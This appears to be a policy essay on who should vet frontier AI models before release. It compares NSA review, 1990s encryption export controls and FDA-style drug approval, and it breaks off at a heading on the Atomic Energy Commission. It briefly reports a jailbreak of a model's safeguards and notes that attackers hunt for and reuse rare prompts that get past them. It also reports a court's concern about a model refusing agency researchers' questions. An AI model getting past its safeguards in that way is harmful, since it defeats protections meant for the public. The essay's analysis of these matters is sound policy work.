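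### An agency that attacks and defends

The NSA looks for flaws in software so that it can spy on foreign computers, and it also helps to protect American ones. Foreign and American computers often run the same software, so the agency has to choose between telling the manufacturer about a flaw, which loses it a way in, and keeping quiet, which leaves American users exposed too.

This risk became real in 2017, when attackers spread the WannaCry ransomware with EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The attack disrupted hospitals in Britain. Microsoft said the tool came from a collection stolen from the NSA. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

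A model that finds flaws quickly would make this conflict more frequent. Under the order, the government can have such a model up to 30 days before the hospitals and banks that might use it to repair their networks. Section 3 does not require the NSA to report the flaws it finds in that time. It calls for "appropriate" restrictions on how the government uses a model, which may forbid using it to spy. The administration has not published those restrictions.

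The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute repairs. The Treasury leads it, and the NSA and CISA take part. The Treasury and CISA give defenders two allies inside the system, but the NSA may also learn of flaws before anyone has repaired them.

Most agencies count a repaired flaw as a benefit of releasing a model, but some repairs deprive the NSA's spies of flaws they could exploit. The NSA might therefore prefer a longer delay than the danger to the public justifies. It might also want a quick release if it expected a rival to publish a similar model and American networks needed repair first. Outsiders can't tell which motive prevails, and the conflict of interest would remain even if every official involved acted honestly. This conflict matters much more if the NSA makes the final decision than if it only supplies test results to another body.

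### The gatekeeper as customer

The Department of War also wants to use the models itself. Trump's memorandum of 5 June directed national security officials to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and Axios reports that agencies had 120 days to speed up their purchasing. The department therefore has a reason to approve a model it is waiting for, and a quarrel with the model's maker would give it a reason to hold the model back.

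The quarrel with Anthropic began over the contract terms for Claude, its family of models. Anthropic let the department use Claude but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology from the appeals court's opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

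Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that his use of a defence procurement law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. Lin also found that the department had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about its position.

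The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the second law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the person need not be hostile. The majority also excused the department's failure to follow the required procedure before the designation. In its view, Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

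The majority's evidence included an occasion when Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also objected that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Henderson dissented, reading the law as requiring malicious intent.

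The ruling gives the department broad discretion. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of most developers. Anthropic petitioned the full court for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant it.

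Hegseth had an understandable reason to avoid Claude, since a commander can't easily plan around software that may refuse an order. That justifies buying another product, but it has no bearing on whether the public can use Claude safely. The military also kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC.

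The designation applies to military supply chains and is separate from the NSA's review, but the NSA's director answers to Hegseth. A developer negotiating with Hegseth's department over autonomous weapons while the NSA holds its next model for testing would find it hard to believe that the two were unconnected.

### Could a cyber agency judge biological risk?

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological virus more infectious, but was ordinary at hacking, would not be a covered frontier model, so the order would not require the NSA to examine it.

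Congress or the president could extend the benchmark to biology, but the NSA's main advantage would not apply there. Testers can build a copy of a network and see whether a model can break into it. But someone has to follow a model's laboratory instructions to find out whether they work, which takes much longer and may be dangerous. Testers therefore often rely on substitutes, such as having specialists mark the model's answers to difficult laboratory questions. As an agency of codebreakers and network specialists, the NSA would have to borrow these laboratory specialists from elsewhere and would struggle to tell when they were wrong.

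Intelligence would still help establish whether any group is trying to make such a weapon and what that group lacks, but the rest of the judgement needs biologists. The Commerce Department's testing centre already evaluates biological risks, although it too would need outside laboratories for some of the work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump gave another intelligence official a leading role on 4 October, when he created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton came to intelligence only in 2026. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, he was previously a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. He calls AI a national security issue and opposes a pause in its development.

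The Force has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth as members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also includes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

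Their main task is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend what part the federal government should play in overseeing it. If the period runs from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Under the reported charter, they will also consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. None of these announced tasks gives the Force power to block a model. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

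The White House has released little about the Force, so most public information about it comes from press reports and Clayton's interviews. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted its charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate prosecutions involving AI and deal with the Force on the department's behalf.

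Clayton may go further than the review in Executive Order 14409 by requiring incident reports. On 17 October he said that the Force was considering this requirement and that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. His example was a test in which Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Officials would learn from such reports about failures after a model's release, which a 30-day review before release can easily miss.

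The Force does not separate the department's interests as a customer from the government's oversight of developers. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk, because it would not allow the military uses his department wanted. As a vice chair, he will help recommend how the government should oversee Anthropic and its competitors.

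## What changed when encryption controls moved to Commerce?

In 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which took over the licensing at the end of that year. The State Department had licensed most of these exports as it licensed weapons, with advice from the NSA. The move is the closest historical test of whether the choice of agency matters, because the department changed while the technology stayed much the same.

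Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Trying every 56-bit key therefore takes 65,536 times as long as trying every 40-bit key. Banks and software companies wanted long keys to keep intruders out, but long keys also kept the NSA out of foreign communications.

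### Encryption as a munition

Under the Arms Export Control Act, a company needed the State Department's permission to export anything on the department's Munitions List. For encryption, the NSA advised on how sensitive the product was and who would use it. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), officials could take as long as they needed and refuse on very general grounds, and courts could not review the decision. The council's expert committee concluded that the controls had two purposes, to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government inspect and influence commercial products, since every exporter had to ask permission.

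Many of the working rules were unwritten. The State Department generally allowed exports with 40-bit keys, but the committee could find no analysis behind that number and suspected a political compromise. Officials usually approved stronger products for banks and American-controlled firms, but a seller often couldn't find out in advance whether a foreign customer counted as American-controlled.

By then 40-bit encryption gave little protection. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A few months later, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did it in the same time with one $83,000 computer. The controls also left some legitimate users exposed. Intruders copied files from a multinational company's office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard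 to install there because the site was Chinese-owned.

Academics needed permission too. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, described his encryption program, Snuffle, in a paper, in source code and in English instructions, and asked the State Department whether he could publish them. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" any of the three, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Putting the code on the internet could count as an export because foreigners might read it. The department did not clarify that the paper was exempt until after Bernstein sued.

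### The transfer of November 1996

Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 on 15 November 1996. In a memorandum that day, the White House (1996) still warned that international criminals could use encryption to threaten Americans, but it also cited the growing use of encryption to protect privacy and the importance of the encryption market to the American economy. The State Department kept control of encryption products designed for military use.

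The White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) exempted encryption from some of the rules that made Commerce easier to deal with. Commerce normally had to consider whether buyers could get an equivalent product abroad, because if they could, refusing a licence might cost an American company the sale without keeping the technology from the buyer. For encryption, the order left this to the Commerce Secretary's discretion. It also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote on encryption licences. Finally, it required officials to control encryption software for what it could do, not for any information it contained, a distinction that later became important in court.

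The administration wanted key recovery in return for easier exports. Under key recovery, someone other than the user can supply a spare key, so officials with legal authority can read messages without the user's knowledge. In *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years if they had a satisfactory plan to develop or market products that included it. Companies had to renew this permission every six months by showing that they were keeping to the plan.

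No statute restricted the use of encryption inside the United States. The administration was therefore using export permission to influence products it could not regulate at home. Companies complained that making separate domestic and foreign versions was impractical. Commerce Secretary Lutnick made a similar bargain with Anthropic before lifting the controls on Fable 5 in June 2026.

### How agencies vote on a licence

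Commerce issues the licence, but other departments can review any application. The White House's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995) set out this procedure a year before the transfer. For encryption, the voting departments were Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and Justice, along with the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The NSA had no vote of its own, but it is part of the Defense Department, which did.

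1. Commerce has 9 days to refer an application to the other departments.
2. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A recommendation to deny must cite the law and regulation that support it, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.
3. If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, decides within 14 days.
4. A department that objects has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries. The committee decides by majority vote within 11 days.
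5. A dissenting department then has 5 days to appeal to a board of department heads, which also votes within 11 days.
6. The head of a department that loses there has 5 days to appeal to the president.

These periods add up to 90 days, the limit for settling an application or sending it to the president. Time officials spend waiting for certain kinds of information doesn't count toward the limit, and the president has no deadline.

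Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, estimates in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that about 1% of applications reach it and that departments appeal 5% to 10% of its decisions. At those rates, the assistant secretaries would see only 5 to 10 of every 10,000 applications. Kim says that chairs overruled the Defense Department only when the facts or the regulations didn't support a denial, though she is defending her own record. Applicants learn the outcome but not the details of the discussion.

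Soon after the transfer, lawyers complained in FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle* that the wider review gave the FBI and the NSA an effective veto. Their parent departments, Justice and Defense, had no formal veto because the other departments could outvote them. But either could keep appealing until the case reached the president, and the exporter might lose the sale in the meantime. Commerce officials who expected such a fight had a reason to refuse the licence or ask for a weaker product.

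The 1995 procedure gives other departments a vote on licence applications, but not on the decision to require a licence. They therefore had no vote under it when Lutnick imposed a new licence requirement in his letter of 12 June 2026. They could have voted only if Anthropic had applied for a licence.

### What opened encryption exports

After the move, exporters could immediately sell 56-bit products if they accepted the key-recovery terms, and the government had deadlines for reviewing their applications. Otherwise the Bureau of Export Administration kept most of the old system, including case-by-case review of many products for consistency with national security and foreign policy. Its officials wrote that the transfer "maintains a continuity of controls". They had a legal reason to stress this, because new controls would have triggered extra requirements, but the rules support their claim.

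The larger changes came over the next four years. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

| Date | Licensing department | What companies could export |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the transfer | State | 40-bit products in general; stronger ones for banks and American-controlled firms |
| December 1996 | Commerce | 56-bit products with a key-recovery plan; any key length with key recovery |
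| May 1997 | Commerce | Any key length in products designed for financial transactions |
| 1998 | Commerce | 56-bit products without a key-recovery plan; any key length for insurers, medical users and some other businesses |
| January 2000 | Commerce | Any key length for non-government users, and retail products for governments too, except in seven countries |
| October 2000 | Commerce | The same terms for government and non-government users in 23 countries, generally without a 30-day wait |

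Most of these permissions required a technical review first. Even so, a company that could not sell a product with a 128-bit key to an ordinary foreign manufacturer in 1997 usually could in 2000. Commerce was in charge in both years, so the difference came from a change in the standard for approval, not from the choice of department.

Several pressures changed the export policy. Businesses and privacy groups objected to key recovery because they did not trust the arrangements for holding the keys, and in 1998 the administration dropped it as a condition for exporting 56-bit encryption. Companies also argued that foreign competitors would take their customers. The House committees on the judiciary, commerce and international relations approved versions of a bill to loosen the controls, while the armed services and intelligence committees produced much stricter versions. The administration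 announced the most important relaxation in September 1999, four months after Bernstein won his appeal. The timing suggests that the courts had some influence, but it doesn't show how much.

Which agencies reviewed exports also mattered, though their involvement did not prevent liberalisation. After a further relaxation in 2002, the Department of Commerce still required many mass-market products to undergo a 30-day technical review by the department and the NSA. After the review, however, companies no longer needed a licence for most sales. Being consulted therefore gave the NSA much less power under the new standard than under the old one.

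The move to Commerce may still have helped. All of the large relaxations came after it, and Commerce had a duty to promote trade that the State Department did not. Commerce might also have pushed for change inside the government without leaving a public record. But the State Department had been loosening its own rules since 1983, and in 1990 it let Commerce take over some mass-market software. Nobody can know whether the State Department would have gone as far by 2000 if it had kept control.

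On this evidence, moving controls to a new department makes little difference by itself. If a president moved the review of covered frontier models from the NSA to Commerce but kept the classified benchmark and the NSA's advice, developers would probably notice little change. Publishing the threshold for approval and the grounds for refusal would help them more, whichever agency applied them.

### *Bernstein v. United States*

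Bernstein's case tested whether the government could require a licence to publish code. He won against the State Department's rules in 1996. After the transfer he added Commerce to the suit, and the trial judge struck down its rules as well. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed two to one on 6 May 1999.

The majority held that Snuffle's source code was speech because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts rarely allow prior restraints and are especially suspicious of them when officials have unlimited discretion. The licensing standard, "national security and foreign policy interests," put almost no limit on that discretion.

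The court applied a test from an earlier case about film censorship. Under that test, officials must decide whether to block speech within a short, fixed time, and a court must be able to review the decision quickly. The government may also have to go to court itself and prove that the restriction is justified. The encryption rules failed the first two requirements, so the judges did not decide whether the third applied. The rules' 90-day limit did not meet the first requirement because officials could send an application to the president and wait indefinitely.

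The government replied that it controlled encryption code for what the code did, as Clinton's order required, and not for the ideas in it. The majority answered that code does not lose constitutional protection just because it is also useful. Judge Nelson, who dissented, thought that most people who export encryption code want to give others a working tool, so the rules regulated conduct and only occasionally affected speech. His description fits most software exports but fits Snuffle poorly, because Bernstein had left out a component the code needed to encrypt anything. Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to show that the government's distinction between controlled and uncontrolled functions was absurd.

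The victory did not last as a precedent, because on 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the earlier opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Before the rehearing, the government announced further changes, and in January 2000 it exempted publicly available source code from the licence requirement. According to The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, Bernstein filed an amended complaint in 2002, arguing that the new rules were still a prior restraint. As in the Legion LegalTech suit of 2026, the government had relaxed its restrictions before an appeals court could settle the matter.

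### Are model weights speech?

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that model weights are not speech, because they only instruct a machine, whereas programmers read source code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against transmitting dangerous weights would regulate what they do, not what they express. But another Lawfare essay contends that language models have a strong claim to be pure speech, because they model human expression and developers build them from it.

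The argument against protection is stronger for the weights themselves. They are billions of numbers that people can't read and don't use to explain ideas to each other. The *Bernstein* majority also declined to say whether object code was protected, and weights resemble object code more than source code. A paper explaining how to train the model would be much easier to defend as speech. Whether the model's answers to users are protected is a separate question.

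Vagle's conclusion makes sense even if weights are not speech, because the same protections would have addressed the main complaints about Lutnick's order. But if courts did treat weights as speech, the government could face a much harder test. The *Bernstein* majority noted that a prior restraint on national security grounds requires proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A developer's admission that it cannot rule out its model helping a novice make a biological weapon would probably not meet that standard.

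### Where the comparison fails

Encryption threatened the government mainly by making surveillance harder. A terrorist could use it to hide a plan, but not to carry out the attack. A model that finds and exploits flaws in a hospital's network can contribute directly to the harm, so rules as liberal as those for encryption in 2000 would be riskier for such a model.

A government can also have a hosted model withdrawn, as happened with Fable 5. An agency that can reverse a mistake this way can approve a hosted model sooner. Encryption software was harder to withdraw because anyone who had downloaded a program could keep using it, and by March 1996 one company had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. Open-weight models are closer to encryption software in this respect.

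Key length was also simple to regulate. Officials could raise a limit from 40 bits to 56, and every exporter would know what the change meant. No comparable number measures how much an AI model would help an attacker, so an agency that wanted to relax its standard for AI would first have to work out how to write that standard.

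## Could AI models be approved as medicines are?

No single number shows that a medicine is safe either. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore makes each company run experiments on its drug, then weighs the harms they reveal against the benefits. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which developers would release new AI models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The order that President Trump signed less than four weeks later did not require such proof.

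### How a drug reaches patients

Congress gave the FDA most of its power after disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid version of a common strep throat drug after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. As *Certified Safe* recounts, a 1938 law then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the morning-sickness drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and also required evidence that a drug works.

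A new drug now goes through six steps.

1. **Permission to test on people.** The maker tests the drug on animals and sends the FDA the results with a plan for human trials. The agency has 30 days to review them, according to the University of Florida, and a local ethics board must also agree. This protects volunteers and tells the agency about a drug years before anyone can buy it.
2. **Phased trials.** In phase 1 a small group takes the drug, mainly to check its safety. Phase 2 gives a first indication of whether it works, and very few drugs get further. Phase 3 usually involves 300 to 3,000 people and supplies most of the safety data, according to the FDA's *Step 3*. More people take the drug only after smaller groups have done so without serious trouble.
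3. **Proof by the maker.** The company and the FDA agree in advance what a trial must measure, such as whether tumours shrink, so the company can't pick a flattering measure afterwards. It then submits its results, and reviewers normally have 6 to 10 months to decide.
4. **The labelled use.** The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, at a stated dose. The company may not market it for anything else, although doctors may prescribe it for other conditions.
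5. **Monitoring after sale.** Doctors, insurers and companies report bad reactions, and the FDA searches health records for others. Trials are too small to reveal every rare side effect.
6. **Withdrawal.** The FDA can have a drug taken off the market, but companies recall most dangerous drugs themselves, because selling them would ruin their reputation.

Requiring companies to prove a drug's value also changed what people know about medicines. In the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Since 2007 the FDA has had to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs, so doctors who could never run a trial can see why the agency trusted one. Insurers provide another check because they can refuse to pay for approved drugs that do little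 good.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of these steps have a counterpart for AI, but some work much less well.

| Step for a drug | Closest step for a model | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to test on people | Permission to train a model | The agency must judge abilities that don't exist yet |
| Phased trials | Staff, then trusted partners, then the public | Early use may not measure anything |
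| Proof by the maker | The developer's tests, checked by an agency | Experts disagree about what would prove safety |
| Labelled use | Permitted uses, enforced by classifiers | Users can disguise what they want |
| Monitoring after sale | Records of how people use the model | Nobody keeps such records for open-weight copies |
| Withdrawal | Switching the model off | Nobody can switch off open-weight copies |

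*Certified Safe* describes such a scheme in detail. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computation would need permission before training began, because a thief could copy a finished model before its release. The developer would first have to forecast the model's abilities and show that it could protect the model from theft. During training, the agency would list its requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment for each. If the model met every requirement, the agency would issue a document stating how the developer may deploy it.

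Developers already release some models in stages. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group. These releases resemble phased drug trials, but a preview for trusted partners can end without anyone comparing or measuring anything. In a phase 3 trial, doctors usually compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't.

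Trials are also designed for failures that happen by chance. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance (0.9999 to the power of 3,000) that nobody in a trial of 3,000 people will suffer this harm. If a million people later take the drug, it will injure about 100 of them, which is terrible but limited. But if one prompt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, an attacker can search for that prompt, use it repeatedly and publish it, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of the danger. Testers have to search for failures as attackers do, and they can't know when they have searched enough. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of a launch that followed extensive testing.

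Unlike a medicine, a model has no dose or single use, and further training or new tools can change what it does. A model that can only describe an attack in a chat window may be able to carry it out if given control of a computer. Requiring a new approval for every change would make developers wait before repairing a safeguard, but without any new approvals, people would soon be using a model that differed from the approved one.

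The tests are disputed, though less so for cyberattacks. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls hacking ability a relatively objective question, because a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't. This is a good reason to begin with cyber capabilities. But a success is more convincing than a failure, because a better-equipped tester might still get the model to exploit the flaw a month later. Even a success can leave room for dispute, as the Fable 5 jailbreak did.

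Approving AI models as medicines are approved could also be too slow. A drug takes 8.5 years on average to go from early laboratory work to approval, according to Friends of Cancer Research. OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 preview less than three weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 the following month. If a review took 10 months, a foreign developer might publish an equally good model before the American one reached customers.

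A hosted model, though, is easier to regulate than a drug in two respects. Its developer can refuse a forbidden request when the user makes it, while a drug company can't stop a patient from taking a pill for the wrong reason. The developer can also withdraw the model within hours. By contrast, the FDA had to send out nearly all its inspectors and chemists in 1937 to find the remaining bottles of a poisonous medicine. Open-weight models are harder to regulate than drugs in both respects, since users can remove the safeguards and make more copies.

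### Who wanted an "FDA for AI"?

Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, before today's models existed. In 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for a new agency to license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities".

The 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* distinguished licences to deploy a model from licences to develop one, and compared deployment licences to drug approval. Anderljung and his co-authors thought licensing might be excessive for the models of that time and wanted it only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm. They also wanted governments to develop standards and hire experts first, because an agency that knows less than the companies it regulates can end up serving their interests. By 2026 there was much better evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities, but the standards were still unsettled, especially for biology.

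Supporters of approval emphasise the information it gives the regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew lessons from the FDA for general-purpose models. *An FDA for AI?*, a Tech Policy Press interview with its authors, explained that an approval requirement lets the regulator see valuable information before a risk spreads. It also makes the developer prove its case. Without the requirement, an agency has to find the danger itself, usually with fewer engineers and less access to the model than the developer has.

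The AI Now Institute put the idea to a group of experts on medicines and AI. Many of them answered, "No, at least not in that exact form." The institute concluded that the FDA's approach suits particular applications better than the general models behind them, because nobody can list every use of a general model in advance. Approving individual applications makes sense for software that screens job applicants or reads X-rays, but it doesn't work for the dangers discussed here, because someone using a model to attack a hospital won't submit that use for approval. To stop the attacker, an agency has to control the model or the attacker's access to it.

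Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell reached a similarly cautious view in their 2024 paper, also called *An FDA for AI?*. They found it hard to define the product an agency would approve, since several companies may train, adapt and deploy the same model. They also argued that some of the harms are too poorly understood to assign them probabilities, and that harm can spread beyond the model's user. But they thought better tests and experience with milder rules could make approval more practical. *Certified Safe* cites their paper when discussing how hard it is to write a complete list of safety requirements, but is much more optimistic about approval overall.

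Opponents expect approval to slow progress and protect large companies. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called approval a "recipe for technological stagnation". Even the AI Now Institute, which wants stronger regulation, accepts that the FDA's requirements have reduced competition between drug companies. Supporters answer that an agency could exempt small developers by reviewing only models trained with enormous amounts of computation. That exemption would become less useful as training became more efficient. *Certified Safe* notes that in late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. The agency would then have to lower its threshold and review more companies, or let capable models through unexamined.

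### What happened to Hassett's proposal

Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) reports that Hassett was responding to Anthropic's disclosure of its Mythos model. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) names CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, as a possible reviewer. The idea had opponents inside and outside the administration. According to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026), chief of staff Susie Wiles reportedly played down Hassett's remarks. David Sacks, who co-chaired the president's science council, argued that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, and he wanted the government to strengthen American networks rather than restrict American companies.

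Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it at short notice, saying it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had each spoken to him in the day or so before. Yet the draft was already voluntary and, according to Görgen, who quotes the leaked text, also ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security says that clause was added in the final order, but the quotation suggests that officials had abandoned compulsory approval before Trump intervened.

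When Trump signed the final order on 2 June, Sacks praised it for forbidding a new licensing scheme and addressed fears that it could "morph into an 'FDA for AI'" (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). So Hassett got early government access to some models, but not the proof of safety he had wanted.

Görgen objects mainly to the choice of agency. He points out that the FDA's rules are open to public comment and its decisions can be challenged in court, while the NSA normally works in secret. But he goes too far in treating the FDA as safe from the kind of pressure that delayed Trump's order. The FDA is part of a government department, and industry and Congress have pushed it to approve drugs faster.

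Just Security accepts the NSA's cyber tests but wants the review to be compulsory, because a voluntary one can't bind a reckless developer or one that changes its mind. Compulsory review would fix the order's most obvious weakness, but it would also give a secret standard the force of law.

### What does approval delay cost?

Slow approval harms patients who could have benefited from a drug, and they are harder to identify than patients harmed by a dangerous drug. The FDA has 6 to 10 months for a review, but approval can take longer because the agency can ask for more work. Estimates of the average time from application to approval range from 9.6 months for cancer drugs to 31.7 months for drugs used for pain and anaesthesia.

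In 1992 Congress tried to shorten these delays by charging drug companies user fees. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and agreed to meet deadlines, and reviews became much faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues, compared the benefit of getting drugs to patients sooner with the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. It estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. The harm came to at most about 56,000 years, assuming faster review caused all of it. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest harm, patients gained about 84,000 years.

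These figures depend on economic assumptions about what drugs are worth, and they leave out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. The deadlines may also have done harm. Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in 2008 that the FDA approved many drugs shortly before a deadline, and that these drugs later had more safety problems than others. FDA officials disputed the data, and the number of withdrawn drugs was small. But the finding is plausible, since a reviewer with a week left may dismiss a doubt that she would otherwise have investigated.

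The history of user fees therefore weakens the argument that approval has to be slow. Much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers, and the fees reduced it without removing the requirement for proof. An AI agency could also work faster if it had enough engineers. But the estimate of lives saved doesn't apply to AI. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could do more harm than all the drugs in the study, so an agency couldn't rely on many small benefits to outweigh its mistakes.

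Funding the regulator through industry fees would also be riskier in AI than in medicine. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, and the FDA negotiates with the industry every five years over how to use them. Hundreds of companies make drugs, but only a handful make frontier models, so each would have more influence over an agency that depended on its money. An AI agency might also need to rent computers for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell AI products themselves. Congress could reduce the influence that fees give companies by setting the fee in law and giving them no part in deciding how the agency spends it.

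### The agency or its method?

None of these proposals would give the job to the FDA itself. Its reviewers understand biology and clinical trials, and they already assess medical devices that use AI, but they have no particular knowledge of computer attacks. To oversee frontier models, the FDA would have to build a new cyber agency within itself.

Parts of its method are more useful. An agency and a developer could agree on the tests before training ends. A preview for trusted partners could have a stated aim, such as measuring how often attackers get past a new safeguard, and a preset result that would delay the public launch. Neither step would require a 10-month review or a list of every possible use.

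The hardest part of drug approval to copy is the rule that a company can't sell its product without enough evidence. Rasser's proposed agency would also review models for 30 days before release, but the burden of proof would fall on the government. A restriction could continue only if someone independent had validated the agency's finding. The agency could also choose a milder remedy than withdrawal, such as requiring a repair and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak.

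Rasser's rule is reasonable for most hosted models, because the developer can withdraw one if new evidence appears. It is much riskier for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse their release. The FDA's rule suits those models better, and a developer should have to show that a model is acceptably safe before publishing its weights. Applying this rule to every open-weight model would stop much harmless research, and foreign developers could publish their models anyway. The agency should therefore apply it only to models that have shown dangerous abilities in tests. Such tests are currently much better for cyberattacks than for biology, where a mistake could kill the most people.

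## Can an agency promote an industry and also restrict it?

The Commerce Department has a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an industry and to restrict it. A 1903 law requires it to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce, while export law requires it to decide which sales to stop. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse a drug without failing at another part of its job, because Congress never told it to help drug companies grow. Congress has tried to end dual mandates at two other agencies, one for nuclear power and one for aviation.

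### The Atomic Energy Commission

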